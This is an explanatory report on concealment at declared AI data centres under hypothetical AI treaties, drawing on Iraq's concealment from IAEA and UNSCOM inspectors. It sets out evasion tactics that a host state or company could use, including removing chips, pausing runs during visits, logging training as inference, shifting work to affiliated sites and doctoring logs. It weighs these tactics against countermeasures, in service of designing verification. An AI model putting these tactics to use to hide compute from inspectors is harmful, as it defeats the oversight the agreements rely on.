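# Concealment at Declared AI Data Centres Before Inspections

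## What inspectors would check at a declared AI data centre, and what a host could hide

An AI data centre is a building that houses the processors on which companies and governments train and run AI models. If states agree to limit that training, the most direct way for them to check on one another is to send inspectors to the buildings. Each party would report its large facilities to an inspectorate. A reported facility is a declared site, and the state or company whose site the inspectors visit is the host.

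A host that wanted to break the agreement could build a secret facility, or it could cheat at a site the inspectors already know and hide the evidence from them. Weapons inspectors have met this kind of concealment before, above all in Iraq in the 1990s. As of December 2026, no government has announced a treaty that opens data centres to foreign inspectors, so nobody has had the chance to try it on AI inspectors. So far, only proposals describe what such inspectors would do, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

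### Chips, training and inference

An AI data centre runs on AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models. Technicians mount several chips in each server, fill racks with servers and connect the racks with fast network cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cluster, meaning the computing equipment, from the data centre, meaning the facility that holds one or more clusters. A host could therefore truthfully declare a data centre but omit one of its clusters.

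A model consists largely of numbers called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output and adjust the weights slightly to bring it closer, repeating this for weeks or months. In a large run, thousands of chips share the work and have to keep exchanging results, so the traffic between them is heavy. Operators also save the state of the run at intervals in checkpoints, from which they can restart it after a fault or a deliberate stop.

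Inference is the use of a finished model to answer requests, which leaves its weights unchanged. Small groups of chips can handle separate requests with little communication between groups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves but only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. Such a group could serve text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run, because the connection could not carry the updates that training chips exchange quickly enough. Without such a physical restriction, the same chips can do either job, and an inspector walking between the racks cannot see which one they are doing.

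Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. The total is a product:

C = N × r × u × t

A run performs N × r × u × t operations, where N is the number of chips, r is the peak rate of each chip, u is the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and t is the time. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, used at 40 per cent, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An inspector on site can count the chips and look up their peak rate, but depends on records for u and t because these mostly concern past activity.

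### Why an agreement might limit chips or training

Wasil and colleagues consider two kinds of violation. The first is unauthorised training, such as a run above an agreed FLOP threshold or without a licence. The second is an unauthorised data centre, such as one with more computing capacity than the agreement allows.

Scher and Thiergart treat the computation used in pre-training, the long first stage of training, as a rough proxy for the risk from the resulting model. They say they based their rule on it partly because this makes the verification problem easy to lay out, and that later agreements may also have to cover inference or the later stages of training. AI chips are also convenient to regulate because they have few other uses and thousands of them are hard to overlook. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity, by contrast, has countless other uses, and that code and data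 take up so little space that nobody could account for every copy.

Baker and colleagues set aside the question of whether a FLOP threshold would prevent the harms it targets. They concede that any fixed threshold weakens over time, since better chips and algorithms let developers do more with fewer resources. Their proposals cover only "large-scale" computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Below that scale, inspectors who rely on sampling and estimates may be unable to distinguish a small violation from noise.

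### Routine visits, challenge inspections and continuous presence

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site that requires no suspicion of a violation. Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty, which gave the United States and Russia 18 on-site inspections a year for counting warheads and bombers. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit requested because somebody suspects a violation, and their model for it is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Inspectors can also stay at a site continuously. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate.

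For the host, these arrangements differ in warning time, which runs from when it learns of a visit to when the inspectors reach the equipment. A schedule of routine visits may give weeks of warning. A challenge inspection is meant to give very little, though delays at the gate or in the corridor add to it. Continuous presence gives none, at least for whatever the resident inspectors can observe. At Votkinsk, they could check for a missile too big to hide in a small truck. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could spot racks being taken out, but they would not see code, data and checkpoints leaving by cable.

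Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, doubt that challenge inspections would solve the problem of hosts preparing for scheduled visits. States have tended not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator, and in an agreement between the United States and China the suspect would be a great power itself. The researchers would prefer that anomalies in computing data trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

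They would also rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. Inspectors probably could not visit often enough to rely on visits alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two for each. For the rest of the year it depends on cameras, seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and data sent from the site.

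### The checks, and the evasions that go with them

Wasil and colleagues list seven things that inspectors at a declared data centre might examine.

| Check | What the inspectors would do | Period it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifiers | Match the unique number of each chip to the declared inventory | Day of the visit |
| Approved chips | Confirm that the site uses only permitted models | Day of the visit |
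| Total computing power | Confirm that the site's capacity, in FLOP per second, is under the limit | Day of the visit |
| Hardware integrity | Look for signs that someone has tampered with the chips | Day of the visit, and earlier if tampering leaves marks |
| Security measures | Confirm that the host follows the required protocols | Mostly the day of the visit |
| Chip activity logs | Check that chips ran only licensed code, for the declared purposes and within limits | Since the last visit |
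| Training records | Examine records and transcripts of large training runs | Since the last visit |

Most of the list concerns hardware present during the inspection. Only the logs and training records provide much evidence about the preceding months, and the host keeps both. Wasil and colleagues accept that inspectors probably could not detect unauthorised training during a visit unless the chips kept some form of activity log. That would require an agreement on chip design, and the many chips already in use have no such mechanism. Inspectors who started work soon would therefore be relying on ordinary records written by the host's own software.

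Wasil and colleagues list two ways to evade visits of this kind, hiding hardware and doctoring logs, in a single line of a table. Their entries on other methods include related evasions, such as a developer finishing its work inside an organisation that never registered as an AI developer, or someone modifying a chip so that it reports a false location. They offer these as illustrations and recommend exercises in which one team tries to hide a violation and another tries to catch it. They do not estimate how often hiding hardware or doctoring logs would succeed.

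Inspections are complicated by the fact that honest hosts need secrecy too. A company's model weights and algorithms are among its most valuable property, and a state may regard them as military secrets. Wasil and colleagues therefore expect that inspectors might get enough access to rule out a forbidden training run, but too little to see what tasks the chips are performing. A host that is concealing a violation can cite the same need for secrecy. Baker and colleagues mention a remedy used in nuclear inspections, presuming a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. This works better against outright refusal than against a host that complies slowly and restricts access to some areas for reasons that sound legitimate.

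### Declared uses and undeclared uses

According to Baker and colleagues, the inspectorate has to verify both that declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe something forbidden. An undeclared use can run on a declared cluster or an undeclared one. An undeclared cluster might be in a secret location or inside a data centre that inspectors visit regularly.

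This division matters because a host needs only one gap. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of catching a false declaration, a forbidden but honestly declared use, an undeclared use of a declared cluster, and an undeclared cluster, a rational host picks the violation least likely to be caught. The regime is therefore about as good as min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄). An inspectorate that counts chips perfectly gains little if the host can falsify the logs without risk. Baker and colleagues add that a host might commit small violations at each point, all below the threshold, that add up to a large one. They suggest a margin, for example setting each threshold at half the overall limit.

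### Four tactics

A host could physically remove chips from a declared site before inspectors arrive, or bring in others to replace chips in use elsewhere. This would violate a cap on chip numbers or the duty to keep an accurate inventory.

A host could hide a forbidden training run by pausing it during an inspection. The host would save a checkpoint, stop the run or replace it with permitted work, and resume once the inspectors had gone. Counting chips would not reveal this, because the run breaks a limit or ban on training and every chip stays where it was.

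A host that records training as inference does not have to stop the run. Its declarations and logs list the chips as serving users while they train a model, which breaks both the training limit and the duty to declare uses truthfully.

A host could move prohibited work from the declared data centre to an affiliated site, which is another facility it controls or can use through ownership, contract or state direction. Depending on how the agreement is drafted, this could breach a limit on the host's training across all its sites or a duty to declare every site. If the agreement capped each building separately, the host might not breach it at all. Scher and Thiergart worry about this kind of division, since several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

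In Baker and colleagues' terms, a paused run is an undeclared use of a declared cluster, and training declared as inference is a false declaration. Moving chips or work off the site suggests an undeclared cluster, unless they go to another declared site that also has misleading records.

How much a host could hide would depend a good deal on when the agreement came into force. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years, given serious effort, special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust. That hardware would support compute accounting, which checks that declared uses add up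 to all the computation the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the same technology but say that hosts will probably be able to get around it until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, they suggest relying on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. All four tactics would be easiest in those early years.

### What exists in December 2026

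The nearest thing to a diplomatic basis for inspections is a set of talks between the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A first round had already taken place that month under the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two governments set the next for 27 November (聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

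The stated aims of the US-China AI dialogue do not include inspections. In remarks carried by Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of preventing misunderstandings, sharing practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. A Chinese commentary, 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November round to cover how to grade risks, the rules for reporting incidents and the participation of more countries. Each side would learn from incident reports only what the other chose to disclose.

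At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the summit includes this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA also quoted Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which is hard to reconcile with an international inspectorate. China has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which now has 37 members. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes its purpose as inclusive governance and doesn't mention inspectors.

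As officials and the press have described them, none of these arrangements gives a foreign inspector access to a data centre. The United States is still trying to control who gets the chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

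## Iraq's nuclear programme: secret work at an inspected site and equipment moved by truck

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, a few kilometres south of Baghdad. Iraq had promised not to make nuclear weapons when it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and it had declared the nuclear material at Tuwaitha to the IAEA. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing ways to make material for a bomb. The inspectors discovered this only after Iraq lost the war.

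### What inspectors could see before 1991

At Tuwaitha, Iraq declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building, which took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection after the war, said in an oral history for PNNL, a US government laboratory, that inspectors used to see only two or three facilities there, under heavy escort. Yet *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* (Dillon and Baute) places most of the secret programme's development work at Tuwaitha. The main exception was a project on centrifuges, one of several methods of enriching uranium for weapons, which Iraq housed on the northern edge of Baghdad.

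The inspectors were following their agreement with Iraq, which required them to check declared material at declared installations. Baute (2004) explains in *Timeline Iraq* that governments expected NPT members to keep their promises, so the system had no way to look for undeclared work. The checks of declared material were sound. When inspectors returned in May 1991, the highly enriched fuel for the two reactors appeared to be intact. But they could account for all of that fuel without learning anything about the other three quarters of the site.

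After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in 1981, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar reportedly persuaded Saddam Hussein that Iraq could stay in the NPT and run a secret weapons programme without serious difficulty, according to *Deception Activities*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors at a data centre could also miss secret work if an agreement admitted them to the hall with the declared cluster but not to the rest of the building.

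Iraq also disguised sites it had not declared. Its main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence because it stood inside a large military zone, and its electricity came through a buried cable from a substation several kilometres away. Kelley (2023), a former deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team, writes that American aircraft bombed a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim on the third night of the air campaign. The United States knew that the plant secretly produced uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not.

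### The orders to al-Atheer

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear weapons material and everything connected with it, and had to let the IAEA inspect immediately. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq first replied that it had no nuclear material usable in weapons. A second declaration later that month listed the facilities the IAEA already knew about, but left out Tarmiya and al-Atheer. Al-Atheer was a complex still under construction where Iraq planned to develop and produce nuclear weapons.

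By then the staff of al-Atheer had instructions to prepare for inspectors. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999) summarises the al-Atheer document, a progress report from the complex on how managers carried out orders that a high-level committee had issued in April. The orders were to remove evidence of the real work, move documents to hiding places, alter the site physically, invent cover stories and hold mock inspections.

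Inspectors did not know about the document until August 1995, when Iraq handed it over after the former head of its weapons programmes defected. According to an IAEA report, it runs to 198 pages, covers the year to 7 June 1991 and was issued on 10 September 1991. A UNSCOM briefing reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008) dates it to 4 April, the day after resolution 687 was adopted. That may be the date of the orders, since a document issued in April could not have covered May and June. Whichever date is right, the orders went out before the first inspectors arrived in mid-May.

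That first team had 35 members, and the Iraqis helped it with the declared material. They had moved some of the reactor fuel to pits in farmland during the bombing, and they readily showed inspectors where it was. In the rest of Tuwaitha, though, somebody had removed equipment from the bombed buildings, then damaged the buildings further and covered the traces with debris from other places. Inspectors found burned records inside and outside. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, they noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets that made no sense for such a factory.

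Most of the orders to al-Atheer resemble what inspectors found elsewhere in Iraq, and each has a plausible equivalent at a data centre.

| Order | What inspectors met in Iraq | Possible equivalent at a data centre, and its traces |
|---|---|---|
| Remove evidence | Stripped buildings and burned records at Tuwaitha | Deleted logs and checkpoints, leaving gaps that electricity records may expose |
| Take documents to hiding places | Papers that Iraq withheld until 1995 | Files copied to another site, leaving network records and people who know |
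| Alter the site | Fresh damage and imported debris at Tuwaitha | Rearranged cables or partitions, which photographs from earlier visits could reveal |
| Invent cover stories | Tarmiya as a transformer factory | A false account of what a cluster does, which may not fit its equipment or power supply |
| Hold mock inspections | Coached witnesses in later interviews | Rehearsed staff, whose separate accounts may conflict on details outside the script |

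Hiding a large programme takes many people, and they need instructions. At al-Atheer, managers reported on their concealment work in the same document as their progress on the bomb. A data-centre operator that ordered its engineers to hide work from inspectors would probably also create messages, work orders and witnesses. Inspectors can use this evidence only if they can get to it, which took more than four years in Iraq.

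### The convoy in June

Inspectors understood the strange power supply at Tarmiya once they knew that Iraq was building calutrons there. These machines, Iraq's preferred means of enriching uranium, send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so operators can collect them separately. Each machine needs a great deal of electricity and very large magnets. Iraq had imported iron magnet poles 4.5 metres across in unfinished form to avoid attracting attention.

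Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects outside Tuwaitha and taking them away as soon as the first team left in May. American veterans of the wartime calutron programme then examined the inspectors' pictures of the buildings at Tarmiya. The second team, led by David Kay, arrived on 22 June and set out to find the discs.

Thorne describes two attempts. On the first, Iraqi officials refused to let the team into a military camp that was known to hold the equipment. They let the team in three days later, after protests at the highest level, but by then the equipment was gone.

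Three days later, the team learned where the equipment was and arrived without notice at another large camp. The guards again refused entry. While they argued, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles. In their hurry, some crews had not covered their loads or secured their loading ramps, and several vehicles had stalled. The inspectors took many photographs, which UNSCOM's later briefing dates to 28 June.

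The team did not get into either camp in time. Iraq had three days to clear the first camp, but at the second it had only as long as the argument at the gate lasted, which was enough to get the convoy moving but not to get it out of sight. The pictures also depended on having someone outside who could see the back of the camp while the team leader argued at the front.

An AI inspectorate could copy this part fairly directly by posting people or cameras at every exit before it announced itself, and by treating a truck that left during a delay at the gate as evidence. Chips are much smaller than calutron magnets, but a host removing thousands of them would still need vehicles and loading crews.

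### Why Iraq destroyed weapons in secret

Iraq changed its approach within days. On 30 June it formed a committee under Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. On 7 July it admitted in a new declaration to several enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Most of the equipment was buried around the desert. Iraq still denied that it had been trying to build a bomb.

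The committee also appears to have ordered a secret programme of destruction, which inspectors came to call unilateral destruction. In April Iraq had declared to UNSCOM only some of its missiles and chemical weapons, and no biological weapons. *Amb. Richard Butler's Presentation to the UN Security Council* (Butler, 1998) reports that Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept back 85, and declared 38,000 chemical munitions and kept back 46,000. In July 1991 Iraqi units began blowing up and burying much of this hidden stock, and melted other items down or threw them into rivers. They also destroyed nuclear equipment and documents.

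Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy these weapons under international supervision. The photographs of the convoy had shown that hidden equipment could be found, but supervised destruction would have meant admitting that the April declarations were false and letting inspectors see how far Iraq's engineers had got. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq chose its methods of destruction so that nobody could establish exactly what it had destroyed or how much.

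Because the destruction was secret, Iraq could also hide that it had kept some of the equipment. In July 1991 an officer of the Special Republican Guard hid missile production equipment at his villa near Baghdad, after others had diverted it from the items marked for destruction. It stayed there until March 1992, the same month Iraq told UNSCOM about the destruction and presented it as complete.

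### The standoff in September

The sixth IAEA team arrived on 22 September 1991 to search for documents. Acting on foreign intelligence, it entered an office building in central Baghdad before dawn and found metal trunks full of technical reports on the nuclear programme. Iraqi officials took the trunks back by force and returned them early the next morning, after removing some of the documents. But a few inspectors had hidden papers in their clothes. One of these papers was a progress report from al-Atheer for the first half of 1990, which identified the complex as the place where Iraq was developing nuclear weapons.

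The next day the team raided a second building, the programme's headquarters, and refused to give up the documents it found there. Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors leave the car park with the documents, and television cameras broadcast the scene around the world. The inspectors stayed there until 28 September, then drove away with the documents.

The trunks from the first building still held about 1,300 of the 1,574 technical reports that the programme produced. The second building yielded organisation charts, payrolls and many purchasing records. The inspectors had already learned what Iraq could do from its buildings and machines, and the documents showed them what the work was for. Kelley recalls that about nine in ten members of the raid team were American and that many read Arabic, a skill the team needed because it had to choose quickly among thousands of pages.

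The inspectors had more trouble with digital records. Some of the files they seized in Iraq were on old word-processor disks that they had no machine to read, so the IAEA paid the Iraqi directorate that dealt with inspectors to copy and translate them. According to Kelley, the files contained only dull administrative material. At a data centre, nearly all the evidence would be digital, and much of it would be encrypted. If inspectors relied on the host's staff and software to open it, they would see what the host chose to show. Inspectors would need their own tools and a right to use them, and the agreement would have to settle both in advance.

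### Accounting for what was gone

When Iraq admitted the secret destruction in March 1992, inspectors had to work out whether anything was left. The calculation is a simple one:

R = S − U − D₁ − D₂

Here R is what remains, S is everything Iraq had made or imported, U is what it had used, D₁ is what it destroyed in front of inspectors and D₂ is what it destroyed in secret. Inspectors had only Iraq's account of D₂, so any doubt about D₂ became an equal doubt about R.

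Iraq later wrote to the Security Council that it had kept no records of the destruction because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody", so inspectors dug up the sites. Iraq said that at Al Alam, near Tikrit, it had destroyed material from its missile engine programme. UNSCOM estimated this material at 100 tonnes but could account for only 12. Iraq then explained that it had secretly dug up many of the pieces in 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the metal from this and other melting. They estimated the total at 200 tonnes and verified 50. Iraq then said that it had also dumped some of the material in rivers and canals.

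Iraq had reported ten trucks at Al Alam, but aerial photographs from 1991 showed more than a hundred vehicles, all of which had dispersed before any destruction was visible. Other photographs showed no sign of destruction at the places and times where Iraq said it had blown up missile launchers in July. Iraq then changed the date to October. Iraqi officials had also planted parts of ordinary warheads at one site to make up the number of chemical and biological ones. Butler acknowledged that some of Iraq's other accounts turned out to be correct, but by then inspectors could not tell which without checking each one.

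Jafar, who had headed the nuclear programme, later said that "one cover-up led to another, and another." Milan's *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* quotes the remark from Gudrun Harrer's history of the inspections.

Inspectors eventually accounted for Iraq's nuclear programme more fully than for its missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes. They dug in the desert and made an inventory of the remains. Iraq supplied more documents after 1995, which, together with those in the trunks from Baghdad, made an almost complete set of the nuclear programme's technical reports. By October 1997 the IAEA was satisfied that it understood the programme and that the remaining questions were minor. UNSCOM had no comparable records for the other programmes, and in 1999 it still could not verify Iraq's claim that it had none of those weapons left.

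South Africa built nuclear weapons and dismantled them in secret, then announced this in 1993 and gave the IAEA access to its people, facilities and records. Its declarations about the weapons proved true as far as anyone could determine. Kelley, who investigated them, estimates that the weapons part of the work took about 30 person-days in the field. Checking uranium figures took hundreds more. He estimates that the nuclear inspections in Iraq had taken about 3,000 person-days by 1995. Secret destruction therefore did not by itself make verification impossible. Iraq's case was harder because it had no records to offer and had already lied repeatedly.

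A host could get into the same position at a data centre. Suppose it carries out a forbidden training run, then panics and deletes the model, the checkpoints and the logs. If it later decides to comply, it will be unable to explain months of chip time. Compute accounting has the same form as the sum above, with S replaced by the total computation the chips could have done, and a missing log leaves part of that total unexplained. The host would be worse off than Iraq in one respect, because inspectors can dig up and count the fragments of a destroyed missile, but a deleted model leaves no fragments and the host cannot prove that it didn't keep a copy. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring hosts to keep their logs for a fixed period and to scrap chips only in front of inspectors. It could also offer lighter penalties to a host that confessed before deleting anything.

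### Countermeasures, and how far they carry over

The Security Council had responded to the concealment before the September team arrived. Resolution 707, of 15 August 1991, demanded that Iraq stop its concealment, give inspectors immediate and unconditional access, including to records, and make a "full, final and complete" declaration of its programmes. It also banned almost all nuclear activity in the country. An American U-2 aircraft began taking photographs for UNSCOM the same month.

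Iraq did not produce a complete declaration when one was demanded. It submitted several versions to the IAEA. After the disclosures of 1995, the agency rejected a 74-page version, and it took two more years of discussions to get one of more than 2,000 pages. By then inspectors had enough documents to tell when something was missing. An AI agreement could easily require a complete declaration of clusters and training runs, but the requirement would be of little use until the inspectorate had its own evidence to compare with the answers.

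An AI agreement could not easily include the powers behind the clause. Iraq accepted them as a defeated country under sanctions, and Dillon and Baute describe the inspectors' rights of access as far beyond anything a state would concede voluntarily. The inspectors also relied on foreign intelligence to find the magnets and the documents. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would probably have the best intelligence on the other's data centres, and the country being inspected would have good reason to suspect any tip from its rival.

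#### Environmental sampling

Iraq could strip a laboratory overnight, but it could not easily remove every trace of uranium. In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe walls, equipment or the ground with a cloth, and analysts check the cloth for microscopic particles. A few particles are enough to show that somebody handled nuclear material there, and their composition can show whether it was enriched. In South Africa, sampling unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site. Inspectors traced it to a workshop that had handled both enriched and natural uranium. The IAEA used sampling extensively in Iraq, and Baute counts it among the most effective tools of nuclear verification.

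Sampling also led to false accusations against Iraq, because some Iraqi samples were contaminated at the IAEA. The agency later introduced strict procedures to prevent such contamination.

Computation leaves no particles, so inspectors could not use swipe samples to find out which chips had trained a forbidden model. The nearest substitutes would be records held by a third party, such as an independent electricity company's meter readings, or devices that inspectors install to record what the chips do. Meter readings may show that a cluster was busy but not what it was computing. Recording devices could show more, but only from the day they are switched on, whereas uranium particles had been accumulating at Iraqi sites for years before anyone looked for them. Inspectors would also need a procedure for checking odd readings before accusing anybody, as the IAEA learned from its contaminated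 samples.

#### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's lasting response to what happened at Tuwaitha was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplement to its ordinary inspection agreements. It requires a state to provide more information about its nuclear activities, including a description of every building on a declared nuclear site, and gives inspectors access to more places. Baute believes that if inspectors had had this authority, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha.

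Under the standard text of the protocol, the IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit. If inspectors are already at a site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

The right to see the whole site would also work well for AI data centres. A host that declared one cluster would have to describe every hall in the complex, and an inspector could ask to see the hall next door that same afternoon. Inspectors could also compare the site's electricity and cooling with what the declared chips need, much as the electrical distribution cabinets at Tarmiya revealed the plant's purpose.

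The nuclear notice periods suit data centres less well. Two hours' notice leaves little time to remove racks of servers from a building where inspectors are already present, but a full day may be enough to load many trucks. For chips, an agreement might therefore borrow the nuclear periods or shorten them somewhat. But an operator can pause a training run in minutes, and no practical notice period would be short enough to prevent that. Preventing it would require monitoring that continued between visits.

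The protocol binds only states that agree to it. In 2001, four years after its adoption, Dillon and Baute complained that governments had been slow to sign it and even slower to bring it into force.

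## Iraq's biological weapons plant declared as a civilian factory

Iraq built Al Hakam to make biological weapons, then declared it to UNSCOM as a civilian factory. Inspectors walked through the production halls, took samples and eventually installed cameras, but it still took them almost four years to get Iraq to admit what the plant was for. They had more access than the inspectors at Tuwaitha, who missed Iraq's nuclear weapons work because they had no right to enter most of the buildings.

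Iraq chose the site in March 1988 and began producing botulinum toxin there in April 1989 and anthrax bacteria in May, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of October 1995, a report by UNSCOM's chairman. Iraq said the plant made about 6,000 litres of concentrated toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990, but UNSCOM had not verified these figures. Iraq kept the plant so secret that the coalition did not identify it before the Gulf War and so did not bomb it (United Nations, 2005).

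### A cover story with real products

In May 1991 Iraq told UNSCOM that Al Hakam would in future make vaccines or other products of microorganisms, such as single-cell protein (animal feed made from microbes, usually yeast). UNMOVIC, the inspection body that succeeded UNSCOM, wrote the fullest account of what followed, *The Biological Weapons Programme*.

Iraq then turned the plant into a working factory. It extracted protein from brewery waste for chicken feed, and made a bacterial pesticide against an insect that attacks maize and a little bacterial fertiliser. By the end of 1995 Al Hakam had 210 employees and the shell of a large new protein plant. Iraq could start quickly because it had the results of genuine protein research from the early 1980s at a pilot plant in Taji.

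Inspectors first heard of the protein in autumn 1991, the fertiliser in April 1992 and the pesticide that December. UNMOVIC thinks Iraq probably needed to expand its cover story because UNSCOM doubted the first version. The Trench reports that Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the weapons programme who directed protein work at the plant, said in 2003 that he had been instructed to call Al Hakam peaceful.

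### What the equipment could not settle

The main machines at Al Hakam were fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes in a nutrient liquid. A fermenter that grows yeast for chicken feed can also grow anthrax. Most of the plant's fermenters came from a civilian veterinary laboratory in 1988, and were used first in the weapons programme and later in the feed factory.

The first inspectors to visit, in September and October 1991, suspected that Iraq had planned Al Hakam as the next stage of a biological weapons programme. Its buildings stood in three separate areas on a site of 3 by 6 kilometres, an odd layout for a feed factory. Later teams asked for a commercial justification and did not get one. The fermenters at Al Hakam held at most a few thousand litres. Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological team, told The Christian Science Monitor (*The inspections maze*) that most protein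 producers scoff at fermenters of under 100,000 litres.

The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* of April 1995, another report by UNSCOM's chairman, lists more oddities. The design included expensive filters for air entering and leaving the animal house, which would be useful for experiments with infectious agents but unnecessary for feeding trials. When inspectors asked for another building's ventilation plan, Iraq replied that the page was lost. Iraq described the plant as one of the largest protein plants in the world, but could produce no public announcement of it. It had also lied on an export document, stating that a fermenter bought for Al Hakam would go to a different organisation at a different site.

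Iraq had an explanation for most of this. It said the filters prevented the spread of animal diseases and the small fermenters were for pilot production. Inspectors tested a dryer at the plant for several biological agents and found none. After one inspection in 1994, an internal report concluded that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated some of the team's inspectors, according to a former UNSCOM official's account summarised by CBW Events.

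The inspectors were looking for evidence of past production at a plant that now made something else. The 16 cameras UNSCOM had at Al Hakam by spring 1995 could have helped catch Iraq resuming weapons production, but could not show what the fermenters had held in 1990. In 1996 UNSCOM took samples containing anthrax spores from a dump on the site, and laboratories later matched the spores to the strain Iraq had declared using for weapons. But by then Iraq had already said that it had dumped its deactivated stocks there.

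### The growth media

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological work. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried to match the equipment and growth media Iraq had acquired to their known uses. Growth media are the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Unlike fermenters, they are used up, so anyone who bought large quantities must have grown a lot of bacteria, still have the media, or have lost or discarded them.

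UNSCOM could learn about the purchases without relying on Iraq. In December 1994 it wrote to a handful of governments to ask whether they knew of any sales of biological materials to Iraq. Israel supplied copies of records showing sales of 10 tons of growth media, according to intelligence experts cited by JTA, a news agency.

According to the United Nations report of April 1995, an Iraqi state import agency, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division, bought nearly 39,000 kg of growth media in 1988. Iraq said that the Ministry of Health had needed the media for diagnostic tests in hospitals, and that the size of the order was a one-off mistake.

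| | Hospital diagnosis in Iraq | The agency's imports in 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Under 200 kg a year | Nearly 39,000 kg |
| Types | Many, some used far more than others | A few, not including those hospitals used most |
| Packaging | 0.1 to 1 kg, since media spoil quickly once opened | Drums of 25 to 100 kg |

At 200 kg a year, the hospitals would have taken 195 years to use 39,000 kg. The manufacturer guaranteed the material for four or five years, long enough for the hospitals to use about one tonne.

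UNSCOM then looked for the media and found about 22 tonnes in storage, still in large packages. Another 17 tonnes were missing. Hospitals would have used at most 1.4 tonnes from 1988 to 1994, even if they had relied entirely on these imports, leaving more than 15 tonnes unexplained.

Iraq said it had sent the missing media to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the records, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had not sent replacements, although it had tonnes of the same media in good condition. Iraq produced documents showing deliveries to a Ministry of Health store, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

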